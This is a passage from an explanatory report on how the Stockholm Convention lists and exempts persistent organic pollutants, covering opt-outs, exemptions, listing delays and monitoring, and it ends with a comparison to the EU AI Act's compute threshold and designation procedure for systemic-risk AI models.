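The PBDEs show how much the choice can matter. DecaBDE breaks down into PBDEs that the COP listed in 2009. If those listings had covered every substance that breaks down into the listed ones, as the PFOA listing does, they would arguably have included decaBDE eight years before it got its own listing. They would probably not have included DBDPE, which can lose bromine atoms but does not become a PBDE that way because carbon, not oxygen, links its rings. Only a definition that covered pairs of heavily brominated rings, whatever the link between them, would have included both.

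Such a definition would have been hard for the committee to defend in 2009, because it would have required evidence on chemicals that few people had studied. It would also have faced more opposition, since each additional use gives another industry a reason to object. The International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN) nevertheless urged governments at the 2022 COP to widen future nominations to prevent regrettable substitution. Its closing statement, which appears in *Interventions at BRS COP 2022* (2022), also welcomed the listing of PFHxS.

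The best argument against defining chemical families very broadly is that some relatives are safer. A molecule that looks like a POP may break down quickly because of one weak bond, and a ban on the whole family would ban it too. Companies would then have less reason to develop safer versions. Broad definitions are also unfair to small firms and poorer countries if compliance depends on laboratory methods they cannot afford.

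A broad definition with specific exceptions answers part of this objection. The PFOA listing covers substances with a particular structure but leaves out perfluorooctyl bromide. A manufacturer that wants to keep selling a related chemical therefore has a reason to produce evidence that the chemical is different. Under a narrow definition, the manufacturer can sell the related chemical until a government nominates it and the committee completes another review. For families whose tested members have repeatedly turned out to be POPs, such as the chlorinated paraffins, it makes more sense to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

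## How governments are bound, and how they are excused

When the COP bans a chemical family, the ban applies only to governments that have accepted it. Most governments accept a new listing by doing nothing for a year. Eighteen have kept the right to ratify each listing before it applies to them. A government that accepts a listing may still be able to use the chemical for some years under an exemption.

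### Why a listing is a treaty amendment

Adding a chemical to the Convention's lists legally amends the treaty, because the lists are annexes and Article 22 makes them part of it. As the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General keeps its official records and notifies the parties of changes. He announced the three listings of May 2025 in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025).

National authorities take the same view. The Dutch treaty database, Verdragenbank, gives those three listings their own treaty number in *Amendments to Annex A to the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*. In *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024), the UK government presented Parliament with a batch of listings going back to at least 2013.

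The procedure is lighter than for other amendments only after the COP has adopted the text.

| What changes | How the COP adopts it | When it takes effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text (Article 21) | Consensus, or a three-quarters vote as a last resort | 90 days after three-quarters of the parties ratify | Parties that ratify |
| Annexes A, B and C (the lists) | The same | One year after the depositary's notice | Every party that has not opted out, except those with an opt-in declaration, which must ratify |
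| Annexes D, E and F (the criteria and information requirements) | Consensus only | On the date in the COP's decision | Every party |

If 160 parties voted for or against a listing, it would need 120 votes, and 41 could block it.

The first two rows differ mainly in what happens when a government does nothing. It stays outside an amendment to the main text, but a new listing binds it after a year. Many governments are slow to ratify measures they don't object to, so binding them by default probably brings in far more countries than persuasion would.

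No party can opt out of a change to the criteria, and the opt-in declarations do not cover such changes. This is because the committee reviews each chemical once for all the parties, and it could not do so if half of them used a bioconcentration cut-off of 5,000 and the other half 2,000. But the consensus rule also lets any one party block a change. The depositary's register, the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, lists ten sets of amendments to Annexes A, B and C since 2009 and none to Annexes D, E or F.

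A government can therefore decline a listing that results from a review, but it must accept the criteria used in the review. This seems sensible, because a country that declines one listing affects mainly its own duties, while a country with its own criteria would disrupt every review.

### Opting out of a listing

A party that cannot accept a listing must tell the depositary in writing within one year of being notified of it. The party does not have to give a reason, and it can withdraw its refusal at any time, after which the listing binds it. By March 2026, nine parties had sent twelve refusals.

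| Party | Chemicals declined | Date of notice | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | The nine chemicals listed in 2009 | August 2010 | December 2016 |
| New Zealand | HBCDD | August 2014 | December 2016 |
| Serbia | HBCDD | August 2014 | July 2017 |
| European Union | HBCDD | November 2014 | April 2016 |
| Japan | Dicofol, PFOA | November 2020 | October 2023 (dicofol), February 2025 (PFOA) |
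| Japan | PFHxS | October 2023 | No |
| Singapore | Dechlorane Plus, UV-328 | December 2024 | No |
| United Kingdom | Methoxychlor, Dechlorane Plus, UV-328 | February 2025 | No |
| Thailand | Dechlorane Plus, UV-328 | February 2025 | No |
| European Union | UV-328 | February 2025 | No |
| Norway | UV-328 | February 2025 | No |
| Ethiopia | UV-328 | February 2025 | No |

Most of these governments are not hostile to the treaty. Norway and the European Union nominated the chemicals that the committee was due to screen in 2026. Governments usually seem to opt out because their domestic law is not ready. Before the treaty took effect, the European Commission (2003) proposed that it should have to notify non-acceptance whenever the Union failed to implement a listing within the year, "to avoid situations of non-compliance".

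The Union did this with HBCDD, a flame retardant used in polystyrene insulation, which the COP listed in 2013. Two days before the deadline in November 2014, the Union notified the depositary of a "temporary legal conflict" between the listing and its own rules on the chemical, and said it would accept the listing after 21 August 2015. Two days before that date, it said it needed more time. It finally accepted in April 2016, seventeen months after its first notice.

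Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, had promised to accept the listing on the same day in August 2015 but did not ask for its extension until November. The treaty has no provision for extending an opt-out, so one could argue that the listing had bound Serbia since August.

Every opt-out made before 2023 has ended, but New Zealand took more than six years to accept the 2009 listings, and Japan took more than four to accept the listing of PFOA.

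### The eighteen opt-in countries

Article 25(4) lets a country declare, when it joins the treaty, that no change to the three lists will bind it until it ratifies that change. The United Nations counts eighteen parties with such a declaration: Argentina, Australia, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Botswana, Canada, China, Guatemala, India, Mauritius, Micronesia, Moldova, Russia, Slovenia, South Korea, Uzbekistan, Vanuatu and Venezuela. They are just under a tenth of the 186 parties, but China and India alone have about a third of the world's population.

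An older list in the University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* includes twenty countries. Slovakia, Spain and Estonia have since withdrawn their declarations, and Uzbekistan joined the treaty with one in 2019. A party can withdraw its declaration at any time, but the treaty has no procedure for making one after joining.

The declaration can delay a listing's effect on a country by years, as it did with HBCDD. The HBCDD listing took effect for most parties on 26 November 2014. A listing binds an opt-in country on the ninetieth day after ratification. China ratified the HBCDD listing on 27 September 2016, so its duties began on 26 December 2016, 25 months after those of most parties. India accepted the listing on 18 December 2020, so its duties began in March 2021, a delay of more than six years.

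India has never accepted the listing of endosulfan, the insecticide on which it lost three committee votes. China ratified that listing in December 2013. When India accepted eight listing decisions on one day in 2020, it left out endosulfan and pentachlorophenol, which the COP had listed over India's objection. Fifteen years after the COP listed endosulfan, India therefore has no duty under the treaty to stop its farmers from spraying it. They may have stopped anyway, since a country can ban a chemical at home without accepting the listing.

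The next table shows how many of today's eighteen opt-in countries have accepted at least one listing from each conference. Countries have had more time to accept older listings, so the third column counts only acceptances made within 40 months of the depositary's notice.

| Year of listing | Chemicals | Accepted within 40 months | Accepted by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine, including PFOS | 4 | 13 |
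| 2011 | Endosulfan | 4 | 11 |
| 2013 | HBCDD | 4 | 9 |
| 2015 | Pentachlorophenol and others | 2 | 8 |
| 2017 | DecaBDE, short-chain paraffins and others | 3 | 7 |
| 2019 | PFOA, dicofol | 5 | 5 |
| 2022 | PFHxS | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | Methoxychlor, Dechlorane Plus, UV-328 | Too early | 1 |

The third column shows that these countries have always been slow to accept listings, so the last column doesn't necessarily mean they are losing interest. They often accept a backlog of listings all at once. Bangladesh accepted listings from six conferences on a single day in November 2022, and Argentina accepted listings from four in January 2023. South Korea is the most regular. It accepted the 2023 listings on 29 April 2026, and they took effect there on 28 July, according to the United Nations' *Republic of Korea* (2026). That was still 17 months later than for most parties.

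The register lists no acceptances by Australia, Bahrain, Uzbekistan or Vanuatu. Such a country can still help decide what others must ban. In May 2025, for example, the COP appointed an Australian expert, Adam Barlow, to the committee for a term starting a year later.

A country that has not accepted a listing still faces some trade restrictions. The treaty's trade rules treat it as a non-party for that chemical, so it can import the chemical from a country that has accepted the listing only on the terms for non-parties, including the annual certificate. This puts some pressure on countries that import the chemical, but very little on one that makes its own.

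### The 2025 listings on their way into force

At its meeting in Geneva, which ended on 9 May 2025, the COP agreed to list chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and long-chain PFCAs. The depositary sent out the notice on 16 December 2025. Governments have a year from the notice to opt out, so the listings take effect on 16 December 2026, about 19 months after the conference.

In early October 2026, none of the three bans was in force, and a party still had about ten weeks to opt out. The number of refusals so far may not be a good guide to the final total, because five of the six parties that opted out of the 2023 listings did so in the final week.

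China, India, Russia and the other opt-in countries do not have to do anything by December. For them, each of the three listings takes effect 90 days after they ratify it, if they ever do.

### Exemptions and the register

A party that accepts a listing may still need the chemical for a while. A specific exemption lets it produce or use the chemical for a limited time and for a purpose named in the annex. The exemption applies only to parties that register for it. For example, the entry for medium-chain paraffins, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2026), permits production "As allowed for the Parties listed in the Register".

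The secretariat keeps this register, which is public. A country that needs no exemption does not register, and the full ban applies there. The South African government, for example, noted when announcing the 2025 listings that it had already banned chlorpyrifos.

Under Article 4, a registration normally expires after five years. The COP can extend it by up to five more years if the party explains why it still needs the chemical. Once no party remains registered for a particular exemption, no party can register for it again.

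In 2025, the COP extended South Korea's registered exemptions for PFOA and PFOS firefighting foams by four years, to 2 June 2030. South Korea uses PFOA foam in already installed equipment for fighting liquid fuel fires. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many governments had reservations about the precedent, and that some suggested narrowing the exemption or restricting it to South Korea.

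Under the original expiry date, an opt-in country that ratifies late seems to get both a later ban and a later end to its exemptions. South Korea accepted the PFOA listing on 5 March 2021, so the listing took effect there on 3 June 2021, and the exemption expired almost exactly five years after that. For most parties, the listing had taken effect in December 2020.

Acceptable purposes, which exist only in Annex B, have no fixed end date. A party notifies the secretariat that it intends to use the chemical for one of them, and the COP reviews from time to time whether the chemical is still needed. DDT has had an acceptable purpose since the treaty began. In 2025, many countries, particularly in Africa, said they could not phase it out that year because they lacked alternatives for controlling malaria. The COP concluded that DDT was still needed "only in a few specific settings" and decided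 to review the need again in 2027.

### What the COP added in 2025

The COP listed all three chemicals the committee had recommended, but with much wider exemptions. The change was largest for chlorpyrifos. The committee had recommended exemptions for four crops, but the final list has 18, including cotton and maize, which the committee had rejected, as well as wheat, soybeans, cocoa, barley and teff.

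The exemption limits each crop use to named pests. A farmer in a registered country may spray barley only against termites, but soybeans against ten pests. Governments did reject a general exemption for agriculture, which would have left little of the ban. Many of them cited food security and said no alternative had proved effective under their own conditions.

The exemptions for medium-chain paraffins will last much longer than the usual five years. Until 2036, factories may use the chemicals in metalworking fluids for heavy-duty work in eleven named sectors, from aerospace to nuclear power. Exemptions for some military pyrotechnics and heat-resistant coatings run until 2041, about fifteen years after the ban begins. Those for many spare parts also run until 2041, unless the product they repair goes out of service sooner. Parties that register for the metalworking exemption must protect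 workers who handle the fluids. The COP plans to review the exemptions at its fifteenth meeting, probably in 2031.

The long-chain PFCAs caused less trouble. Their exemptions cover semiconductors for replacement parts and spares for vehicles no longer in mass production, again until 2041 at the latest.

### Reopening the UV-328 listing

For the first time, the COP also reopened a listing already in force to add an exemption.

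The committee had understood that aircraft makers would replace UV-328 before the ban took effect. But when the ban took effect on 26 February 2025, many countries were still waiting for aircraft that contained the chemical in sealing tape and adhesives. Accepting delivery might have breached the treaty. Several governments opted out of the whole listing for this reason, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Ethiopia opted out the day before the deadline and two months later proposed a five-year exemption for these aircraft parts.

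Other governments worried more about what companies would learn from the case than about the quantities, which were low. If an industry can get an exemption after the listing, it has little reason to take part in the committee's review. A company that spent money on a substitute in time for the ban would also lose out to a competitor that had waited.

The COP granted the exemption in one decision and tried to limit the precedent in another. The exemption covers use but not production and expires by the end of 2030. Parties that rely on it must report every year on the quantities they use and their progress towards a phase-out. In the second decision, the COP "strongly urges" parties not to use the amendment procedure again to add exemptions once the committee and the COP have considered a chemical.

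That wording has no legal force. Article 22 still allows any party to propose such an amendment, and a later COP can adopt it. Colombia's delegate called the situation absolutely extraordinary, but the next government short of spare parts will probably make the same claim.

Because an exemption is part of the annex, adding one is also an amendment. The depositary sent out the text on 9 October 2025 in a second notice, also titled *Amendments to Annex A* (United Nations, 2025), so the exemption takes effect on 9 October 2026, more than 19 months after the ban it was meant to soften. In the meantime, a country that had accepted the listing and taken delivery of such an aircraft had no exemption to rely on. Opting out gave faster relief and covered every use of the chemical.

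### Were the extra exemptions justified?

When the committee met that autumn, critics of "just in case" exemptions also called for stricter rules. An observer from South Africa wanted governments to show that they had assessed several alternatives before asking for an exemption, and Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia made a similar point.

The replies were partly about late information. Besides the missing data from industry and defence, Timo Seppälä of Finland pointed to governments that had examined their own uses of a chemical only after the committee had finished. Xuezhi Xiao of China said national policies sometimes made it hard to get information from the companies using a chemical. But Seppälä also recalled a case where the committee's evaluation left out data that industry had supplied.

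The committee's chair, Peter Dawson, defended the parties' right to ask for more and acknowledged that the committee had limited time to review every use.

Dawson was right about the law, but the right to add an exemption does not make a particular exemption necessary, and neither does the late arrival of data. An army that kept its uses of a chemical secret until the last moment may have no substitute, or it may not have looked for one. The COP could not easily tell which, because it was negotiating dozens of requests in under two weeks without a technical review.

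The South African proposal would help with this, but it would be hard on poorer countries that cannot pay for studies of alternatives. A fairer version might grant late requests for a short period and have the committee check them afterwards. The COP did roughly this for the aircraft parts when it asked the committee to assess the parties' reports in time for the 2027 conference. Most of the other late exemptions have no such check before they expire.

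The two bodies are also less separate than the criticism implies. Two committee members, Seppälä and Lamin Jaiteh of The Gambia, chaired the COP group that negotiated the exemptions. *Toxic Pesticide Chlorpyrifos and Large Chemical Group Set for Global Bans*, from the campaign network IPEN, still welcomed the listing of chlorpyrifos and the long-chain PFCAs as an important step for global health.

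### The price of agreement

The best evidence that these escape routes help governments agree comes from the Rotterdam Convention, whose parties met in Geneva during the same two weeks. A Rotterdam listing is much milder than a Stockholm ban, because it only requires exporters to obtain the importing country's informed consent. But adding a chemical to the Rotterdam list requires consensus, and the listing then applies to every party.

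On 4 May 2025, the Stockholm parties agreed to ban chlorpyrifos, with exemptions. Four days later, the Rotterdam parties failed to list it because Russia objected. Russia has an opt-in declaration under the Stockholm Convention, so it could let that ban pass without being bound by it. Under the Rotterdam Convention, it could avoid the listing only by blocking it for everyone. The Rotterdam parties have also failed to list chrysotile asbestos, although they agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria. Six countries opposed listing it in 2025.

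The comparison is imperfect because the Stockholm parties can also vote if they fail to reach consensus, and a government that expects to lose a vote may prefer to join a consensus. But the vote and the opt-out probably depend on each other, since governments would be less willing to accept majority voting on bans if the losers could not opt out.

It is harder to say whether these ways of avoiding obligations persuaded countries to join the treaty. China, India and Russia made opt-in declarations when they joined or soon after, which suggests the option mattered to them. The United States could have made the same declaration but still has not ratified the treaty.

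The drawback is that a ban can leave out many of the countries that matter most. When the UV-328 listing took effect, eighteen opt-in countries had not accepted it and six other parties had opted out, which left 162 of 186 parties bound. If the European Union's refusal also covered its member states, as its share of responsibility for the treaty suggests, the number falls to 136. The European Union, China, India, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States were all outside the ban, and together they probably have most of the world's chemical industry.

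The listing still has an effect. Many of these countries have their own controls. Companies that export to the 136 countries must also supply products without the chemical, and some will find it simpler to stop using it everywhere.

Long exemptions for major uses weaken a listing more than temporary opt-outs do, because they postpone the ban even in countries that have accepted it. Chlorpyrifos, for example, can stay in wide use in any country that registers for all 18 exempted crops. The ban's effect will depend on how many governments do so, which will become clear only after December 2026.

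Refusing every late exemption could still backfire, because a government that cannot get one can opt out of the listing instead. It then has no duties under the listing, whereas a government with an exemption must still stop every other use. If a country opted out of the UV-328 listing because of a few aircraft parts, the narrow exemption gives it a reason to accept the listing and apply the ban to plastics, paints and cars. Aircraft parts cannot be the whole explanation for the United Kingdom, which also opted out of the listing for the pesticide methoxychlor. Ethiopia, which asked for the exemption, will have little reason to stay out once the exemption takes effect.

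## How long listing takes and what it leaves out

A chemical usually spends about four years in the procedure before the COP adopts a ban. Opt-outs and exemptions then delay the ban further.

From 2009 to 2025 the COP listed 25 chemicals on the committee's advice, bringing the total to 37, including the original twelve. The table counts each recommended entry as one chemical, so PFOA, its salts and its related compounds count once, while alpha- and beta-hexachlorocyclohexane (HCH) count as two. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's history of the committee gives no nomination dates and dates some early decisions only to within a few years, so times in the table run from the meeting at which a chemical passed screening. A dash means the history does not give the year.

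| Chemical | Passed screening | Recommended | Listed | Screening to listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 2005 | By 2008 | 2009 | 3½ years |
| Alpha-HCH, beta-HCH, lindane, chlordecone, hexabromobiphenyl, pentachlorobenzene, pentaBDE, octaBDE | 2005 or later | By 2008 | 2009 | 3½ years at most |
| Endosulfan | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 | 2½ years |
| HBCDD | – | 2009–2012 | 2013 | – |
| Chlorinated naphthalenes, hexachlorobutadiene | – | 2009–2013 | 2015 | – |
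| Pentachlorophenol | – | 2014 | 2015 | – |
| DecaBDE | 2013 | 2015 or 2016 | 2017 | 3½ years |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2016 | 2017 | 10½ years |
| Dicofol, PFOA | – | 2014–2018 | 2019 | – |
| PFHxS | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 4½ years |
| Methoxychlor | 2019 | January 2022 | 2023 | 3½ years |
| Dechlorane Plus | 2019 | September 2022 | 2023 | 3½ years |
| UV-328 | January 2021 | September 2022 | 2023 | 2½ years |
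| Chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, long-chain PFCAs | January 2022 | September 2024 | 2025 | 3½ years |

For the eleven chemicals with a definite screening date, the median time from screening to listing is three and a half years, to the nearest half-year, and the range is two and a half to ten and a half years. Including the six chemicals with dashes cannot raise the median for the whole group above three and a half years, because 17 of the 25 took that long or less.

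Nomination adds a few months. Sweden nominated PFOS in 2005, the European Union nominated endosulfan in 2007 and Norway nominated decaBDE in 2013, and the COP listed each of them four years later. A listing then takes effect after a further wait, which is 19 months for the 2025 listings. A typical chemical therefore comes under a binding ban about five and a half years after its nomination, even in countries that accept the listing without delay.

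### Where the time goes

Waiting for meetings takes up most of a typical review. The committee meets once a year and the COP every two years, so even an undisputed review takes two years and seven months or three years and seven months from screening to listing. Most of the reviews with known dates took close to one of those times, which suggests that disputes over evidence delayed few of them by much.

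The pandemic disrupted this calendar. The committee recommended listing methoxychlor, a pesticide, in January 2022, and the COP met that June. Methoxychlor had to wait for the 2023 conference, presumably because a listing requires six months' notice.

Dechlorane Plus passed screening at the same meeting as methoxychlor, but the committee later deferred its risk profile, according to the *Dechlorane Plus draft risk management evaluation*. Chemycal's *Outcome of the 18th meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* records that the committee recommended listing it in September 2022, eight months after methoxychlor. The COP listed both in 2023. PFHxS was delayed longer. The committee recommended listing it in 2019, but the decision had to wait until the face-to-face conference of June 2022.

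Missing data can add years, particularly for large chemical families in long supply chains. An observer from Ireland told the committee in 2025 that the semiconductor industry had known about the reviews of Dechlorane Plus and UV-328 but had learned late from a supplier that its own products contained them. An aerospace association called the stage on controls and costs "too short". It said companies first identify many uses of a chemical, then rule some out as they question their suppliers.

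An observer from Canada and the Finnish member, Timo Seppälä, recalled that the committee had sometimes benefited from spending two years on that stage. As with a deferral, the extra year would not delay the listing of a chemical screened in an odd-numbered year, but would delay it by two years for one screened in an even-numbered year. Several members and observers preferred to contact industry during the first two stages, which would help whichever year the chemical was screened.

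Objections have delayed fewer chemicals, but they could slow future reviews if they change the standard of proof. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the members who held up the brominated dioxins in 2025 wanted a risk quotient, an estimate of the risk from the amounts that reach distant places. The committee usually assesses persistence, bioaccumulation, transport and toxicity separately, then infers from all four that the chemical will cause harm far away. One member could recall only one POP with conclusive evidence of the whole chain from transport to harm. If the committee began to demand such evidence for every chemical, it would have to defer the kind of chemicals it has routinely approved.

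### Too few nominations

These delays don't explain why the committee has so little to review. It could evidently handle more than one chemical a year, since it recommended nine at its first four meetings, but it recommended only 16 at the 16 meetings from 2009 to 2024.

The treaty does not oblige any government to nominate a chemical, as Blepp, Groß and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Development of a List of Potential POP Candidates for the Stockholm Convention*, a study for Germany's environment agency. They found five chemicals under review and no new proposals waiting. At its 2025 session the committee deferred its only candidate, the brominated dioxins, which left the 2027 COP with nothing to list for the first time since the COP began adding chemicals in 2009.

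Incentives are probably part of the reason. The nominating government has to assemble the evidence and may upset its manufacturers, while every country shares the benefit. A country with few toxicologists may also be unable to prepare a proposal, even if its people are heavily exposed. European governments have made many of the nominations, including those of PFOS, endosulfan, decaBDE and the brominated dioxins, so the lists partly reflect what European regulators have studied and are ready to control.

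This affects how much one can conclude from the committee's perfect record. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported 22 out of 22 in September 2024, and three listings in 2025 brought the total to 25 out of 25.

The record counts only recommendations, so it is a poor measure of how well the procedure finds POPs. The short-chain paraffins spent ten years under review without affecting the record, then improved it when the COP listed them. A government can also avoid a defeat by not nominating a chemical. The Bulletin reports that the European Union "stepped back" from nominating siloxanes, silicon-based chemicals used in cosmetics and silicone products. Whatever the reasons for that decision, the record does not include it.

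### How many POPs are unlisted?

Blepp and colleagues noted that tens of thousands of chemicals are on the market. Even a very small share of them could exceed the number the treaty has listed. If 50,000 chemicals were in use, there would be 50 POPs at a rate of one in a thousand, or 500 at one in a hundred. The COP has added an average of one chemical a year since 2009, so it would need 50 years to list 50 POPs, even if companies introduced no new ones.

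Those shares are only illustrations, and finding the real one is difficult because nobody has measured the relevant properties of most chemicals. Researchers use models to estimate them from molecular structure. Blepp and colleagues designed a search in several steps:

1. Choose databases of chemicals to search.
2. Compare each chemical's measured or estimated properties with the criteria in Annex D.
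3. Look for reasons for high concern, such as results well beyond the thresholds, large production volumes or registration under the European Union's main chemicals law.
4. Check the remaining chemicals for evidence of toxicity, monitoring data and existing regulation.

The search found 12 potential POPs for closer study. That number depends heavily on the filters, so it is not an estimate of how many POPs remain.

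The models need little more than a chemical's registry number and a line of text that encodes its structure. A computer can therefore assess thousands of chemicals quickly, but the estimates are rough. When real POPs are rare, even a small error rate means that most of the flagged chemicals are false positives (harmless or short-lived chemicals). Suppose 100 of the 50,000 chemicals are POPs, and a model flags all of them and 1% of the others. It will flag 599 chemicals, and 499 of them, or about five in six, will be false positives.

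Many searches also use looser criteria than the treaty does. Blepp and colleagues found that most earlier studies had looked for persistent and bioaccumulative chemicals without testing whether they could travel long distances. Some of the chemicals those studies identified would stay near their source and so fail the treaty's screening.

The models can miss real POPs as well. The study compared the listed chemicals and those then under review with the numerical thresholds, and found that pentachlorophenol does not meet all of them, though its breakdown product pentachloroanisole does. A search that checked only the chemical on sale would have missed pentachlorophenol, which the COP listed in 2015. The simple models also leave out some of the ways chemicals build up in the body, so they could easily miss one that binds to proteins, as PFOS does.

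More detailed models reduce these errors by simulating how a chemical moves between air, water, soil and ice around the world. One reproduced the levels of endosulfan that researchers had measured in Arctic air, including two seasonal peaks. But such models need data on where and when people released the chemical, which are often unavailable. Blepp and colleagues recommended using detailed models only after a quick search had shortened the list of candidate chemicals.

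A list of several hundred suspected POPs might not require several hundred listings, since many of the molecules might belong to the same few families. Given the false positives, it would be a poor basis for banning them all at once. Governments could best use it to decide which chemicals to measure next. The committee could publish such a list each year, although under the present treaty a government would still have to nominate the chemicals.

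### What monitoring shows

The treaty has a global monitoring plan to help assess whether listings reduce pollution. It initially concentrated on air and on human milk or blood. Pollutant levels in air change fairly quickly when emissions change, while levels in milk show what has built up in a mother's body and what her baby will take in.

The results are encouraging for many of the older chemicals. The *Second Effectiveness Evaluation of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* found declining or low levels of many POPs in people and the environment, but also reported that governments had provided limited reporting. At the committee's 2025 session, an observer from Norway described clear downward trends for the old POPs. Tom Harner of Canada, who co-chairs the group that coordinates the monitoring, confirmed that some of them are now sampled less often. But levels sometimes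 rise again. Harner gave the examples of PFOS and PFOA in the Arctic and PCBs in some areas.

A drop in the amount of a chemical in the environment after a listing does not prove that the listing caused it. Suppose most countries ban a chemical ten years before the COP lists it, and the amount then halves every five years. Only a quarter is left by the time of the listing, and the amount would keep falling at the same rate without the treaty. For example, at least 42 countries had banned chlorpyrifos before the COP listed it, and the treaty's ban does not start until December 2026. Any decline so far must come mainly from national decisions or from farmers switching to other products.

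The treaty probably deserves more credit for declines in countries that had no ban of their own, and for preventing production from moving there. Better evidence of its effect would be a faster decline after a listing came into force, or a larger decline in countries that accepted the listing than in those that did not. Comparing countries works poorly for air measurements, because a country that has banned a chemical still receives it from its neighbours. Breast milk is more useful, but mothers also eat imported food. Seppälä noted that exempted uses continue after a ban, which makes its effect harder to see in the measurements.

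Many countries and newer chemicals have too little data for either comparison. Vincent Madadi of Kenya, the group's other co-chair, said many developing countries had completed only three rounds of measurements in people, too few to establish a trend. The newer chemical families are also slow to analyse. Harner reported that the first baseline for chlorinated paraffins took a year of laboratory work.

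The plan does little to help find new POPs because it collects data only on chemicals the treaty already lists. Blepp and colleagues identified 61 monitoring programmes and related studies around the world, and most of them tracked the same chemicals. The few that also measured unlisted chemicals were in Europe and North America. One of them, Canada's Northern Contaminants Program, started measuring PBDEs in the Arctic in 2002, seven years before the COP listed the first of them, and its results contributed to the debate over their listing. A chemical that no such programme measures may stay off the lists because nobody has the evidence to nominate it.

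## Criteria for designating AI models and capabilities, 2023 to 2026

The European Union tried to avoid the problem of missing measurements by basing its main test for AI models on the amount of computation used to train them, which developers have to estimate anyway.

No international agreement yet lists AI models or capabilities the way the Stockholm Convention lists chemicals. The nearest equivalents are the EU's AI Act, AI companies' own safety policies, and draft treaties that no government has adopted.

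### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many different tasks), such as the language models behind chatbots. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, mainly to assess and reduce that risk. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

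A model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it, according to the Commission's *Article 51* (text current to 27 July 2026). The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token (a piece of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it needs about 9.6 × 10^24 and falls below it.

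Developers must reserve a great deal of computing power before they start training a model, so they usually know in advance whether it will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. The Commission can therefore know about a model before anyone has used it, whereas PFOS had already reached polar bears when Sweden nominated it.

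The calculation has a gap when developers train a model on text that another model has written, as they often do. The European Commission explains that the computation used to write the text counts towards the total if the text is not publicly accessible, but the computation used to train the model that wrote it does not. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, 10^24 to have it write training data, and 5 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on those data. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10^24, well below the threshold, though it may have picked up many of the larger model's abilities.

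### How a company can object

A company whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It can, for instance, offer evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold, and they end only if the Commission accepts the argument.

This reverses the Stockholm procedure, in which a chemical faces no controls until its listing takes effect. The AI company has to show that its model is an exception. The reversal is easier to defend for AI because companies with models in the class must assess and reduce risk, but the models are not banned.

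A company generally cannot cite safety measures to argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. A model whose safeguards stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent still counts as posing systemic risk if it could explain this without them. The Stockholm committee likewise decides whether a chemical is harmful before it considers possible controls.

The comparison with "the most advanced" models is more troublesome. A model that was among the best in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026, and its developer could then argue that it no longer has high impact capabilities. But if the model could help someone attack a power grid in 2024, it can probably still do so, unless the grid's defences have improved. The Stockholm cut-offs avoid this problem because they do not depend on what other chemicals are on the market. Under the AI Act, the Commission could still reject the developer's argument,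 because the developer must show that its model poses no systemic risks, not just that other models have overtaken it.

### Designating a single model

Some dangerous models may need less computation than the threshold. The Commission can designate one of these if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
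- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or a proxy such as cost or energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users there
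- the number of registered end users

Recital 111, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria. A model does not have to meet all of them, and most have no cut-off. Annex D of the Stockholm Convention is stricter because a chemical must meet all four of its criteria.

Most of the criteria in Annex XIII measure how large a model is or how widely it is used. Only the capability tests come close to measuring what a malicious user could do with it. Size and popularity are useful clues, since a fault in a model with millions of users can do widespread damage, but they would be weak evidence of the danger from a small model that only a few skilled people use.

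The Commission is also limited to designating general-purpose models. As a rough guide, it counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A system that only designs proteins would normally fall outside the class, even if its designs were dangerous. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had a rule for such systems. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the limit to 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The Secretary of Commerce could revise both numbers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

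### The scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, which it set up under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The Commission selects the panel's 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

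Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the voting rule, which requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a no vote. The Stockholm committee needs a two-thirds majority, but counts only the members who vote for or against.

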